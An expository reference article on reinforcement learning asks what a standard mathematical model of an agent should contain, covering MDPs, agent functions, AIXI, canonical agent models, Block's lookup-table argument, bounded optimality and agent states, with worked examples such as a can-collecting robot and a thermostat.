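# What a standard model of an agent should include

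## The missing half of the standard picture

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well from the consequences of its actions. Its basic picture is a loop in which an agent sends an action and an environment responds with an observation. The agent might be a chess program, with the board and the opponent as its environment, or a controller that sets the temperature of a vat of bacteria. Researchers have had a standard mathematical model of the environment since the 1950s, but they have not agreed on what a model of the agent should contain.

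"Agent" here means only the part of the pair that receives observations and produces actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. The definition should not settle whether an agent must also have a memory, a goal, a body or some picture of the world, because that is the matter in dispute.

### The terms of the loop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the loop using only a few concepts. The interface is a pair of sets, one of actions the agent can take and one of observations the environment can return. There must be at least two actions, so that the agent has a choice, and at least one observation. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, ...), and it is empty at the start. An environment is a function that takes a history and the agent's next action and gives a probability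 for each possible observation. This definition covers even awkward environments where the next observation can depend on something the agent did a million steps ago.

To compare better and worse behaviour one needs something to measure. The usual choice is a reward, which is a number that arrives at each step, and the return is the accumulated total of rewards from some moment on. In a task with no natural end the plain sum can grow without limit, so researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1:

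G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions based on the current state or the whole history. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of a state as the expected return from that state onwards. This value depends on the policy the agent follows, so each policy has its own value function, which assigns a value to every state.

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. The agent observes the state directly. The process is "Markov" because the next state and reward depend only on the present state and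 action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

The textbook's small example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) return to its base and recharge. If it searches on a low battery, it may run flat and need rescuing, which gives a reward of −3. The textbook leaves most of the other quantities as letters, so the values below are one illustrative choice.

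| Battery | Action | Next battery level | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low", with γ = 0.9. The value of each state is the expected reward now plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state:

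v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 v(high)

The solution is about 16.9 for a high battery and 15.3 for a low one. A robot that always searches gets 14.4 and 11.3, and one that always waits gets 10 in either state. Under the first policy's values, no alternative action is an improvement, so that policy is optimal. The MDP is convenient because a table this small is enough to define the best behaviour and compute it.

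A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the states and their dynamics but hides the states from the agent, which receives only an observation that depends on them. Suppose the robot loses its battery gauge and can tell only whether a rescue has just happened. After one search from a full charge, the battery is still high with probability 0.8. After a second search without a rescue, that probability falls to about 0.70. The robot observes "no rescue" both times, so only the history distinguishes the two cases. The best action in a POMDP can therefore depend on more than the latest observation.

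### A model for one box and not for the other

The table above does not describe the agent that chooses the actions. One robot might solve the two equations in advance, another might learn the same policy by repeatedly running out of battery over a month, and a third might have the policy built into its circuits. Because all three follow the same policy, the MDP does not distinguish between them, and it was never meant to.

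Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a criticism of the whole field. They ask the reader to name one canonical mathematical model of an environment, and then one of an agent. Anyone trained in the field can name the MDP as a model of an environment, or a close relative such as the POMDP or the bandit problem (a choice among several levers with unknown payoffs), but the field has no canonical model of an agent to name. They call the habit behind this imbalance the environment spotlight, the first of their three dogmas. The other two are treating learning as the search for a solution and treating reward as the language of goals.

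The focus on environments has a respectable origin. As Abel and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher who starts from a Markov model inherits efficient, well-understood algorithms and useful theorems, such as the one that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time. Those tools made it natural to ask what solves a given environment and to treat the agent as whatever delivers the solution. Abel and colleagues want to keep this view but balance it with attention to the agent, because the usual diagram has a box for the agent as well as one for the environment.

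Someone might reply that the field has plenty of agent models, because it has plenty of learning algorithms. Q-learning is the example Abel and colleagues take up. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from each action in each state, which for the can-collecting robot is a table of five numbers. After every step the algorithm moves one estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

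Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. This recipe is complete enough to build a working agent, but Abel and colleagues object that it is only one instance of the logic that could underlie an agent. An MDP can describe any of a very large family of decision problems, while Q-learning is a single member of the corresponding family of agents. Offering it as the model of an agent is rather like offering the recycling robot's table as the model of an environment. The recipe does not fit a planner that searches ahead, a fixed rule, or an animal.

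A better reply is that the policy is already the missing model. In an MDP, though, a policy takes the environment's states as its input, so even this description of the agent is defined in terms of the environment. The three authors therefore count the optimal policy among the environment-centred concepts. A policy that takes histories as input avoids this problem because it needs only the interface, and it is the simplest serious candidate for a general model.

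So the complaint is about the lack of an agreed standard. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that several proposals exist and overlap on many points, including Sutton's 2022 sketch of a common model of the decision maker. Their evidence is modest, since they offer no survey of the literature, only a question that they expect readers to find hard. It still seems to have force. In a March 2026 talk on the paper, according to Hadi's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Abel still claimed that no standard model of an agent exists, and compared the state of "agency" with that of "computation" before Turing defined it precisely.

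The most ambitious use of a standard model would be to find general laws that hold for all agents, though Abel and colleagues add "if they exist". They also want axioms that pick out important families of agents, much as special kinds of MDP pick out families of problems. A more modest gain would be clearer terminology. Researchers routinely call an agent "model-based" if it predicts the effects of its actions and "model-free" if it does not, but they rarely define the terms precisely. A standard model could also help them ask questions that are hard to pose in a language built for environments, such as how much an agent loses from limited memory or computation, what difference a body makes, where the agent stops and the environment begins, and what changes when the agent is part of the world it acts on. Hadi records that Ho, who joined the discussion in 2026, asked whether researchers could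 build a space of agents comparable to the space MDPs give them for reasoning about trade-offs across environments.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the diagnosis and go further: they regard the missing theory of the agent as the root of the other two problems. They also ask for more than a mathematical convention, because they think a theory of agency has to rest on an account of how agents arise, down to the thermodynamics of the origin of life. That may be right as a demand on biology, but it is separate from the need for a standard model of the agent. The MDP has been useful for decades without any account of where environments come from, and a model of the agent could likewise be useful without an account of where agents come from.

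### Why a list of properties does not fill the gap

Computer scientists were already asking what an agent is in the 1990s, when "agent" became a fashionable word for certain kinds of software. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, surveyed the uses of the term and found no single accepted definition. In what they called the weak notion, an agent has four properties: autonomy (it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state), social ability (it communicates with other agents), reactivity (it responds promptly to changes in its environment) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals). The stronger notion adds that designers describe or build the system in terms usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. Some writers added other properties, including the ability to move across a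 network and not knowingly communicating falsehoods.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions of an agent and tested several of them against a payroll program. A leading textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing and acting on its environment. The payroll program meets that definition if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting. To exclude it, Franklin and Graesser proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. A thermostat meets their definition, which they accepted. They admitted that the resulting class was too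 large to be useful as it stood, so they suggested dividing it by further properties such as learning, communication and mobility.

Franklin and Graesser compared their classification of agents to mathematics, where one defines a topological space, then special kinds of space, and then proves theorems about spaces that are of two kinds at once. They hoped to treat "mobile, learning agents" the same way. The comparison exposes the weakness of their method. A topological space is a set together with a family of its subsets that obeys stated rules, and every proof starts from those rules. "Pursues its own agenda" supplies no set, function or rule to start from. One can use a list of such properties to sort systems into classes, but not to derive anything about the members of a class. Two careful people may even sort the same systems differently, since nobody has said how fast a "timely" response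 must be.

If two recycling robots differ only in that one can store a single bit about its past, a mathematical model of agents should let someone calculate how much that bit is worth in a given environment. Nobody can calculate this from the words "reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running". Researchers would have the same problem with environments if they could only list them as changeable, uncertain and partly hidden. That description would often be accurate, but it wouldn't define a value function or an optimal policy. The old lists of agent properties are still useful as an inventory of candidate ingredients.

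### Three meanings of "essential"

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan close by asking which ingredients of an agent are "necessary, rather than extraneous". The question is ambiguous because "necessary" could mean at least three things here. The distinctions that follow are this reference's own.

- An ingredient is required by definition if a system without it does not count as an agent. Franklin and Graesser exclude the payroll program on this ground, since its output does not affect what it senses later.
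- An ingredient is required by the analysis if, without it, the model cannot state or prove what somebody wants from it. Nobody can prove that a policy is optimal, for instance, until a reward or some other ranking of outcomes is in place.
- An ingredient is implied by competence if any system that performs well enough must have it, whether or not anyone designed it in. A robot that reliably turns left at one junction and right at the next, when the two look identical, must carry some trace of having passed the first.

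An ingredient can be essential in one of these senses but not in another. Franklin and Graesser count a simple thermostat as an agent even though it has no memory of past temperatures, so memory is optional under their definition. But the robot at the two junctions needs memory to do its job. Two people who disagree about whether agents need memory may therefore both be right, and the same could be true for goals, world models and bodies.

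## The agent as a function from histories to actions

The sparest model of an agent consists of an interface and a rule. For every history, the rule gives a probability for each action the agent might take next. Abel and colleagues adopt this model in their definition of continual reinforcement learning and write it as

λ : H → Δ(A)

where H is the set of all histories and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over the actions. They liken λ to the "agent functions" of Russell and Subramanian, who also studied the programs that compute such functions. A policy that takes histories as its input is the same mathematical object, so Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

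An environment is defined similarly, as a function e : H × A → Δ(O), where O is the set of observations. It takes the latest action as an extra input only because it moves second. Apart from that, the labels "agent" and "environment" could be swapped. When a program plays chess against a person, we can model either player as the agent and the other as part of its environment.

This definition requires very little. A switch stuck at "off" counts as an agent, as long as the interface contains a second action that the switch never takes. An agent function need not involve a memory, a goal or a body, and it may not even be computable.

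Even so, the agent function captures some differences that a policy in an MDP misses. The three recycling robots end up with the same policy. The planner and the hard-wired robot are still the same agent, but the robot that learned the policy is a different one, because its agent function also covers its first day, when it kept searching with a low battery and ran flat.

### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already described agents this way. He models the agent and the environment as two idealised computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes its responses on the other. Each also has working memory that the other cannot reach, an assumption that fails once the agent is part of the world it acts on. Hutter notes that the two machines are symmetric, then partly removes the symmetry by adding a reward to the agent's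 input. His reason is that people will eventually be the agent's environment, and they want to dictate what is good and bad rather than let the agent do so.

Suppose the agent will live for m steps and wants the largest possible total reward. If it knew the probabilities that govern its environment, the best action after each history would follow from the definition of expected reward. AIXI, the best-known agent defined as a function of its history, is Hutter's answer for an agent that does not know them. It considers every program that could be running the environment and is consistent with everything so far. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Write x for a perception, meaning an observation together with its reward r. At step k, AIXI takes the action

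aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[xₖ] max[aₖ₊₁] Σ[xₖ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[xₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets show what each operation ranges over, and the last sum covers the programs that would produce the perceptions x₁ … xₘ in response to the actions a₁ … aₘ. Read from the right, the formula multiplies the total reward of one complete future by the weight of all the programs that would produce that future. It then works backwards from the last step, summing over what the agent might perceive and picking the best action at each point. The result is one action for every history, so AIXI is an agent function, but it is uncomputable.

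This definition assumes so little that one can use it to prove things about every agent at once. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In the first, choosing action 1 at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step, and choosing action 0 brings no reward at all. In the second, the effects are reversed. Any agent function must give action 1 some probability p at the empty history, before an observation could reveal which environment the agent is in. The agent's expected total reward over m steps is then pm in the first environment and (1 − p)m in the second, so in at least one of them it gets no more than half of what an informed agent would get.

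This result applies to AIXI too. Hutter nevertheless argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and he presented its "universal optimality" as a claim he expected to hold, not as a theorem. He showed only the weaker property that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in one.

### A thermostat with two thresholds

A thermostat is a simpler agent than AIXI. Suppose it turns the heating on when the reading is below 19 degrees and off when the reading is above 21. Otherwise, it repeats its last action, which keeps the heating from switching on and off every few seconds around a single threshold. The heating is initially off.

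With this thermostat, the heating is on after readings of 18 and then 20, but off after readings of 22 and then 20. No function from the latest observation to an action can therefore describe the device, but a function of the history can, because the history contains the last action as well as the last reading.

The history can even omit the agent's actions. Hutter notes that a policy's dependence on its own past actions disappears if one repeatedly replaces each action with the rule that produced it. Here, "repeat the last action" leads back to the most recent reading outside the 19–21 band. The heating is on if that reading was too cold and off if it was too warm. If no reading has ever been outside the band, the heating is still off from the start.

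Most of the history turns out not to matter. Sort the readings into cold, middle and warm. With two actions and three kinds of reading, there are 6¹⁰ histories of ten steps, or about 60 million. They all fall into two classes: those after which the heating is on and those after which it is off. Two histories in the same class lead to the same actions from then on, whatever the later readings are. Two histories in different classes come apart as soon as the next reading is 20. A machine with two states therefore does everything the agent function does:

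| Heating now | Next reading below 19 | Next reading 19 to 21 | Next reading above 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | off |
| off | on | off | off |

A thermostat with a single threshold would need only one class of histories, since its response to the next reading never depends on the past. A thermostat with two thresholds has to store one bit, perhaps in the position of a relay. The definition of an agent function doesn't require this memory, but anything that behaves like the two-threshold thermostat must have it.

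### The smallest machine for a given behaviour

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, turn this kind of grouping into a general definition. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent for the agent if

Pr(future actions | future observations, h) = Pr(future actions | future observations, h′)

for every possible course of future observations. This does not mean that the agent foresees what it will observe. Imagine two copies of an agent with different pasts. An experimenter feeds both the same observations and compares how they act. The two pasts are equivalent if no experiment of this kind, however long, could tell the copies apart.

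The equivalence classes then serve as the states of a machine. After each observation, the machine produces an action and moves to its next state, with probabilities given by the agent's behaviour. Baltieri and colleagues call this machine the canonical agent model. Its states retain everything about the past that helps to predict the agent's actions, and no machine with fewer states can do this. The current state, the observation and the action together determine the next state. For the thermostat, the canonical agent model is the table above.

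The construction is slightly narrower in scope than the agent function. Baltieri and colleagues assume that the interaction has no beginning and that its rules do not change with time. Their framework therefore excludes a rule such as "heat on the hundredth step and never otherwise", which is a valid agent function.

Here, a "canonical" model is the unique smallest model of a given behaviour, much as each fraction has one lowest-terms form. The two-state table is canonical in this sense, but it models only one thermostat. When Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan complain that reinforcement learning has no canonical model of an agent, they mean a shared template that researchers can fill in for any agent, as they fill in an MDP for an environment. Baltieri and colleagues do not claim to have provided such a template. Researchers could adopt their construction as one, but they would first have to agree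 that two agents with the same behaviour should always have the same model.

### Three models of one interaction

Baltieri and colleagues apply the same method to the environment and to the interaction as a whole. Each model groups histories by a different kind of prediction.

| Model | What it predicts | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | future observations | any future actions |
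| Agent | future actions | any future observations |
| Joint | future actions and observations together | this agent coupled to this environment |

Their example shows how much the three can differ in size. The environment contains a hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and action 1 holds it unchanged. After either action the agent sees the bit through a noisy sensor, which is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, say 20%. If the sensor shows 1 after a reset, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.8. Each time the agent then holds the bit and sees another 1, the probability rises, first to about 0.94, then to about 0.985, and so on without ever repeating. Each value gives a different forecast of what the agent will see if it holds the bit again. An environment model that covers every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states.

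The agent in the example is a controller with three memory states. It resets the bit, holds it once, and holds it a second time only if the sensor shows 1 after the first hold. Then it starts again with a reset. Its canonical agent model has three states, one for each memory state, and would have the same three in any environment with this interface. Unlike an MDP policy, the model therefore describes the agent without using the environment's states.

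The joint model has five states. The controller never holds the bit more than twice in a row, so most of the infinitely many probabilities never occur. One state covers the moment before a reset, when the old value of the bit no longer matters. The other four correspond to the probability that the bit is 1, which is either 0.8 or 0.2 before the first hold and either 0.94 or 0.5 before the second.

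The unrestricted environment model is infinite because it must cover actions this controller never takes. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a restricted version that covers only the actions the coupled agent might take. Any other action sends the machine to an extra state, a sink, which it never leaves. In the example, the restricted environment model has six states, including the sink. They prove that the joint model always fully determines the restricted environment model, so the restricted model can have at most one more state than the joint model. The result also holds with the roles of agent and environment exchanged. In the example, the restricted agent model has four states, because the noisy sensor can produce any sequence of observations and none of the controller's three states merge.

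No comparable result links the unrestricted models in general. If the environment's state and the agent's state together suffice to predict the joint future, the joint model has at most one state for each pair of environment and agent states. In the example, that bound is infinite and therefore uninformative.

A model built by watching an agent at work may be small only because the agent tries so little. For example, a five-state model of the hidden bit would predict this controller's future perfectly but would be useless for a controller that held the bit ten times.

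### The objection from a giant lookup table

Both the agent function and its smallest machine leave out everything about an agent except its behaviour. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that makes this omission look serious.

The machine converses by teletype for up to an hour. People can type only finitely many conversations in that time, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but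 Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

This machine is an agent function written out as a list. It maps the conversation so far to a distribution over the next sentence. If a person gave the same distribution after every possible conversation, the person and the machine would be the same agent. A similar table for the thermostat, with a row for each history of up to ten steps, has about 73 million rows, and over those steps the table is the same agent as a relay with two positions.

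A natural objection is that the conversation machine could not exist. Block himself put the number of strings at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that the table is finite for any bounded conversation but grows exponentially with the conversation's length. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that no finite table could answer every possible multiplication question, so a finite rulebook that answers them all must contain a method for multiplying.

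Block answers the objection about size by saying that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so his machine only needs to be logically possible. He answers the complaint that it works only for tests of limited length by saying that the same is true of people, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. These replies seem adequate for his purpose. The size of the table makes no difference to the agent function. λ already covers histories of every length, so it is in effect an infinite table, and whether anything could store that table is a separate question.

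A behaviourist can accept the result. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) does so openly. It measures intelligence by performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and holds that if an agent performs well in a wide range of environments, its internal workings do not matter. The paper also rejects adding limited resources to the definition, arguing that the addition is superfluous if such limits are a fundamental part of reality. If a new kind of computer removed them, it argues, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. It adds that no one would think a rat with human-level abilities was more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

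*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) offers a different defence. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. If so, the machine and an intelligent speaker have different agent functions, and the model already distinguishes them. But this does not help with the case that tests the model, in which a table and a reasoner behave identically by stipulation.

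Block thinks people already distinguish intelligence from performance. In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, one as White and one as Black, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but nobody who knew his method would credit him with their brilliance. Block also anticipates the suggestion that intelligence means responding sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He replies that this gives up behaviourism, because it places a condition on how the system works inside.

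The two views of the agent function may be compatible, since Block is arguing about intelligence while Abel and colleagues are defining agents. One can hold that the table and the reasoner are the same agent and that only the reasoner is intelligent. Treating them as the same agent is enough for working out which behaviour earns the most reward in a given environment, but working out what it takes to produce that behaviour requires a richer model.

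### What an agent function cannot express

Most obviously, an agent function leaves out the running time, program length and storage needed to implement it. AIXI and the thermostat are equally legitimate as functions, although nobody could ever run AIXI. Even Hutter's computable variant, which considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most time t, has a computation time of order t × 2^l, so each additional bit doubles that time. The canonical agent model does set a minimum on memory, since any device with the thermostat's behaviour must distinguish two classes of history. But it gives the relay and the 73-million-row table the same two states, even though the table takes far more storage.

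The table and the reasoner differ most clearly in the resources they need. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even an optimally compressed table grows with the number of entries, so a table with enough entries takes a longer program than one that computes the function. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* discusses the reply to Searle's Chinese room that a compact program able to hold a human conversation would have to contain representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, because nothing else would explain its small size. The essay calls this reply interesting but does not conclude that efficiency is what makes a system sentient.

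An agent function also leaves out the agent's mechanism. The planning robot and the hard-wired robot have the same agent function, but they would respond differently to internal changes. If an engineer changed the value that the planner assigns to a collected can, its choices could change in every state. The hard-wired robot stores no such value, so she would have to alter its responses one at a time. An agent function covers only what comes in through the interface, so it can't be used to predict the effect of changing something inside. Abel and colleagues are aware of this, and contrast their definition with accounts that describe the agent's mechanism.

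An agent function can describe a system whose behaviour improves with experience, as it does for the robot that learned to recharge, but it does not separate learning from merely reacting to the past. Abel and colleagues make this distinction by choosing a set of agents, called a "basis", and describing the agent under study as if it switched between members of that set in response to experience. They treat this implicit search as the behavioural mark of learning. They also prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases fit without containing the agent itself.

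Whether the thermostat counts as learning depends on the choice of basis. If the basis contains only "always heat" and "never heat", the thermostat switches between them as the room gets too cold or too warm. If the room keeps doing both, the search never ends, so by this standard the thermostat never stops learning. If the basis also includes the thermostat's own rule, the same device has nothing to search for and just acts.

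## Adding memory and limits on computation

A designer cannot choose an agent function directly. She writes a program for some machine, and the machine may be too slow or too small for the behaviour she wants. Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this should change the goal of artificial intelligence. The field's ideal had been perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence so far. No real system can achieve this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. Russell and Subramanian wanted to know the best a given machine can do, so they needed a model of how it produces its actions.

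### Programs and machines

Their model adds a second level beneath the agent function, made up of a machine M and an agent program l, which has an internal state. At each time step the machine runs the program on the current internal state i and the latest observation o, and this gives a new internal state and an action:

M(l, iₜ, oₜ) = (iₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The machine can execute only a limited number of instructions in one step. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the agent does nothing or repeats its last action, and this counts as part of its behaviour. Every program therefore implements exactly one agent function on a given machine, but many agent functions have no program that implements them. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible on a machine M if some program running on M implements it. Feasibility is stricter than computability because the program must produce the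 right answer at the right moment, not just eventually.

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move in any position, given enough time. Under tournament rules, however, its agent function would be to make no move and lose on time. Some agent function scores the most expected points against human grandmasters, but Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a standard personal computer implements it.

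A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value V, where V is the expected utility over the environments the designer has in mind. A bounded-optimal agent has the program with the highest V among those that run on its machine:

f* = argmax[all agent functions f] V(f)

l* = argmax[programs l for M] V(l, M)

Some program always meets the second standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them does best at tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian did not identify which one.

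The statistician I. J. Good had already suggested that a rational agent should take into account the time and computation its own thinking uses. Russell and Subramanian interpret this to mean that the agent should pick the best combination of computation and action for each decision. But picking the best computation also takes computation, often more than the original problem did. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it ranks whole programs, and the designer chooses the program.

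### Sorting the mail

To prove that a particular design is bounded-optimal, Russell and Subramanian used a much simpler machine. Its program is a list of decision rules, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward for taking the action the rule selects. The machine runs the rules in order, and when time runs out, it takes the action selected by the highest-quality rule it has finished. If the deadline is known, the optimal program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time.

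An unpredictable deadline makes the choice harder. In their small example the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds, and there are three rules: a quick one (2 seconds, quality 0.2), a medium one (5 seconds, quality 0.5) and a slow one (7 seconds, quality 0.7). If the machine runs all three in that order, it gets 0.2 when the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, 0.5 when it falls between 7 and 10, and nothing before that:

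0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The slow rule never finishes. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for a machine that runs every rule twice as fast.

| Program | Value on the original machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| quick rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| medium rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| slow rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| all three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

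No program beats 0.25 on the original machine or 0.455 on the faster one, so the medium rule is optimal on the original machine and the slow rule is optimal on the faster one. Determining which rule is better therefore requires knowing about the machine as well as the environment.

Russell and Subramanian's larger example is a simulated mail sorter that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It scores 1 for the right bin and 0 for the wrong one. It can also reject a letter, and does so if the next letter arrives before any neural network has read the current one. The sorter has 40 networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% at 1 second and 93% at 3 seconds.

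The real sorter behind the example used one network. In the simulation, the best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence performed about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when the letters arrived less regularly, because a sequence produces a rough answer early and a better one later.

These proofs treat the rules as black boxes, and Russell and Subramanian thought strict bounded optimality would be hard to achieve with a larger space of programs. The standard is also fragile, because a slightly faster chip may have a different optimal program. They therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival on the original machine, in the worst case and in all sufficiently complex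 environments. They also showed how to build a single program that handles different kinds of deadline. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units in turn, and a machine about four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline in advance.

Limits on memory can matter as much as limits on speed. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Betrayal is the only equilibrium when players with unlimited resources play a fixed number of rounds. But if each player is a machine whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

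### Agent states

Recent work in reinforcement learning often leaves out the program and the machine and keeps the internal state. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define a bounded agent by four components:

- a finite set S of agent states
- a starting state s₀
- an update rule u, which takes the old state, the last action and the new observation and gives the new state
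- a policy π, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state

At each step after the first, the new state is sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the agent draws its next action from π(sₜ). The agent loses any information about the history that the state does not retain. Any agent function fits this form if whole histories can serve as states, so the important restriction is that S is finite.

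This is enough to calculate how much one bit of memory can add to an agent's reward. Suppose the robot passes the two identical-looking junctions in a loop. It earns 1 for turning left at the first and 1 for turning right at the second, and a wrong turn still brings it to the next junction. A robot with one state has to turn left with the same probability p at both, so its expected reward is p + (1 − p) = 1 per lap, whatever p is. A robot with two states can turn left in one state and right in the other, and switch states after every junction. It earns 2 per lap, so in this example the bit adds 1 per lap.

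The agent state contains everything in the agent that can change, including what it has learned. For a Q-learning agent, the table of estimates is part of the state, and the formula for revising them is part of u. The agent's choices can therefore improve while u and π stay the same. Abel and colleagues hold that their definition covers every agent implemented so far that has no source of random bits. Their examples are DQN, which learned to play arcade games from screen images, and MuZero, which also learned chess and Go. They acknowledge that a random update rule would be more general than their deterministic one.

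A single state for everything is tidy, but it hides the different jobs that memory does. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, divide it into three parts:

- The situational state is the agent's summary of its current situation.
- The epistemic state is what it knows about the environment.
- The algorithmic state is whatever else its computations need from one step to the next.

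In a simplified version of DQN, the last few video frames are the situational state, while the network's weights and a buffer of recent experience are the epistemic state. In another version, the agent trains several networks and picks one at random to follow for a while. The index of the network it is following is algorithmic state.

The robot at the two junctions has only situational state. The opposite case is an agent that repeatedly chooses which of several coins to toss, trying to get heads without knowing the coins' biases. Earlier tosses don't affect later ones, so the agent has no situation to track, but it needs a tally of results to find out which coin is best. The division depends partly on the designer's intentions, since Lu and colleagues define algorithmic state as data "not intended to represent information about the environment".

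Most of an agent's need for memory comes from its epistemic state. If the designer knows that the agent will face one of 64 arcade games, 6 bits are enough to identify the game. If the agent may have to control a robot in any physical setting, identifying the environment takes an unmanageable number of bits, and the agent keeps learning more of them from its history. A bounded agent therefore has to select what it tries to retain knowledge about, which Lu and colleagues call the "environment proxy". DQN's proxy is a function that gives the value of each action, so the agent can forget details of the screen that don't help it estimate that function.

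### A simple agent in a complex environment

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) shows how well an agent using a version of Q-learning can do when its environment is far more complicated than anything it can store. The agent has a fixed rule for updating its situational state, which the paper calls the aleatoric state, and keeps one estimate for each pair of a situational state and an action. It adds a bonus to estimates based on few trials, which encourages it to try neglected actions, and it plans further ahead as it gains experience.

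The paper's example is a service station that can hold one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step, while fast service always takes one step and costs $0.50. The agent's situational state is one bit recording whether a customer is present. The environment is more complex because the chance of a new arrival depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers. If each of the twelve took one step, a new customer arrives as soon as the last one leaves. If any of them took longer, the chance of an arrival drops to about 10% per step. Always using fast service earns $0.50 per step, while always using slow service earns about $0.09.

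Two simpler agents never gave up slow service. One assumed that the arrival rate was fixed. The other could try a little fast service, but a few fast services barely improve a reputation that depends on the worst of twelve. In simulations, the Q-learning agent learned that its choices affected arrivals, and its profits improved.

Dong and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the reward the agent falls short by over T steps, compared with the best long-run average that any policy could achieve. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

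Regret(T) ≤ (120√(nm log(2T²)) + 5τ) T^(4/5) + 4D·T + (54nm + 18 log T) T^(1/5) + 2τ⁵

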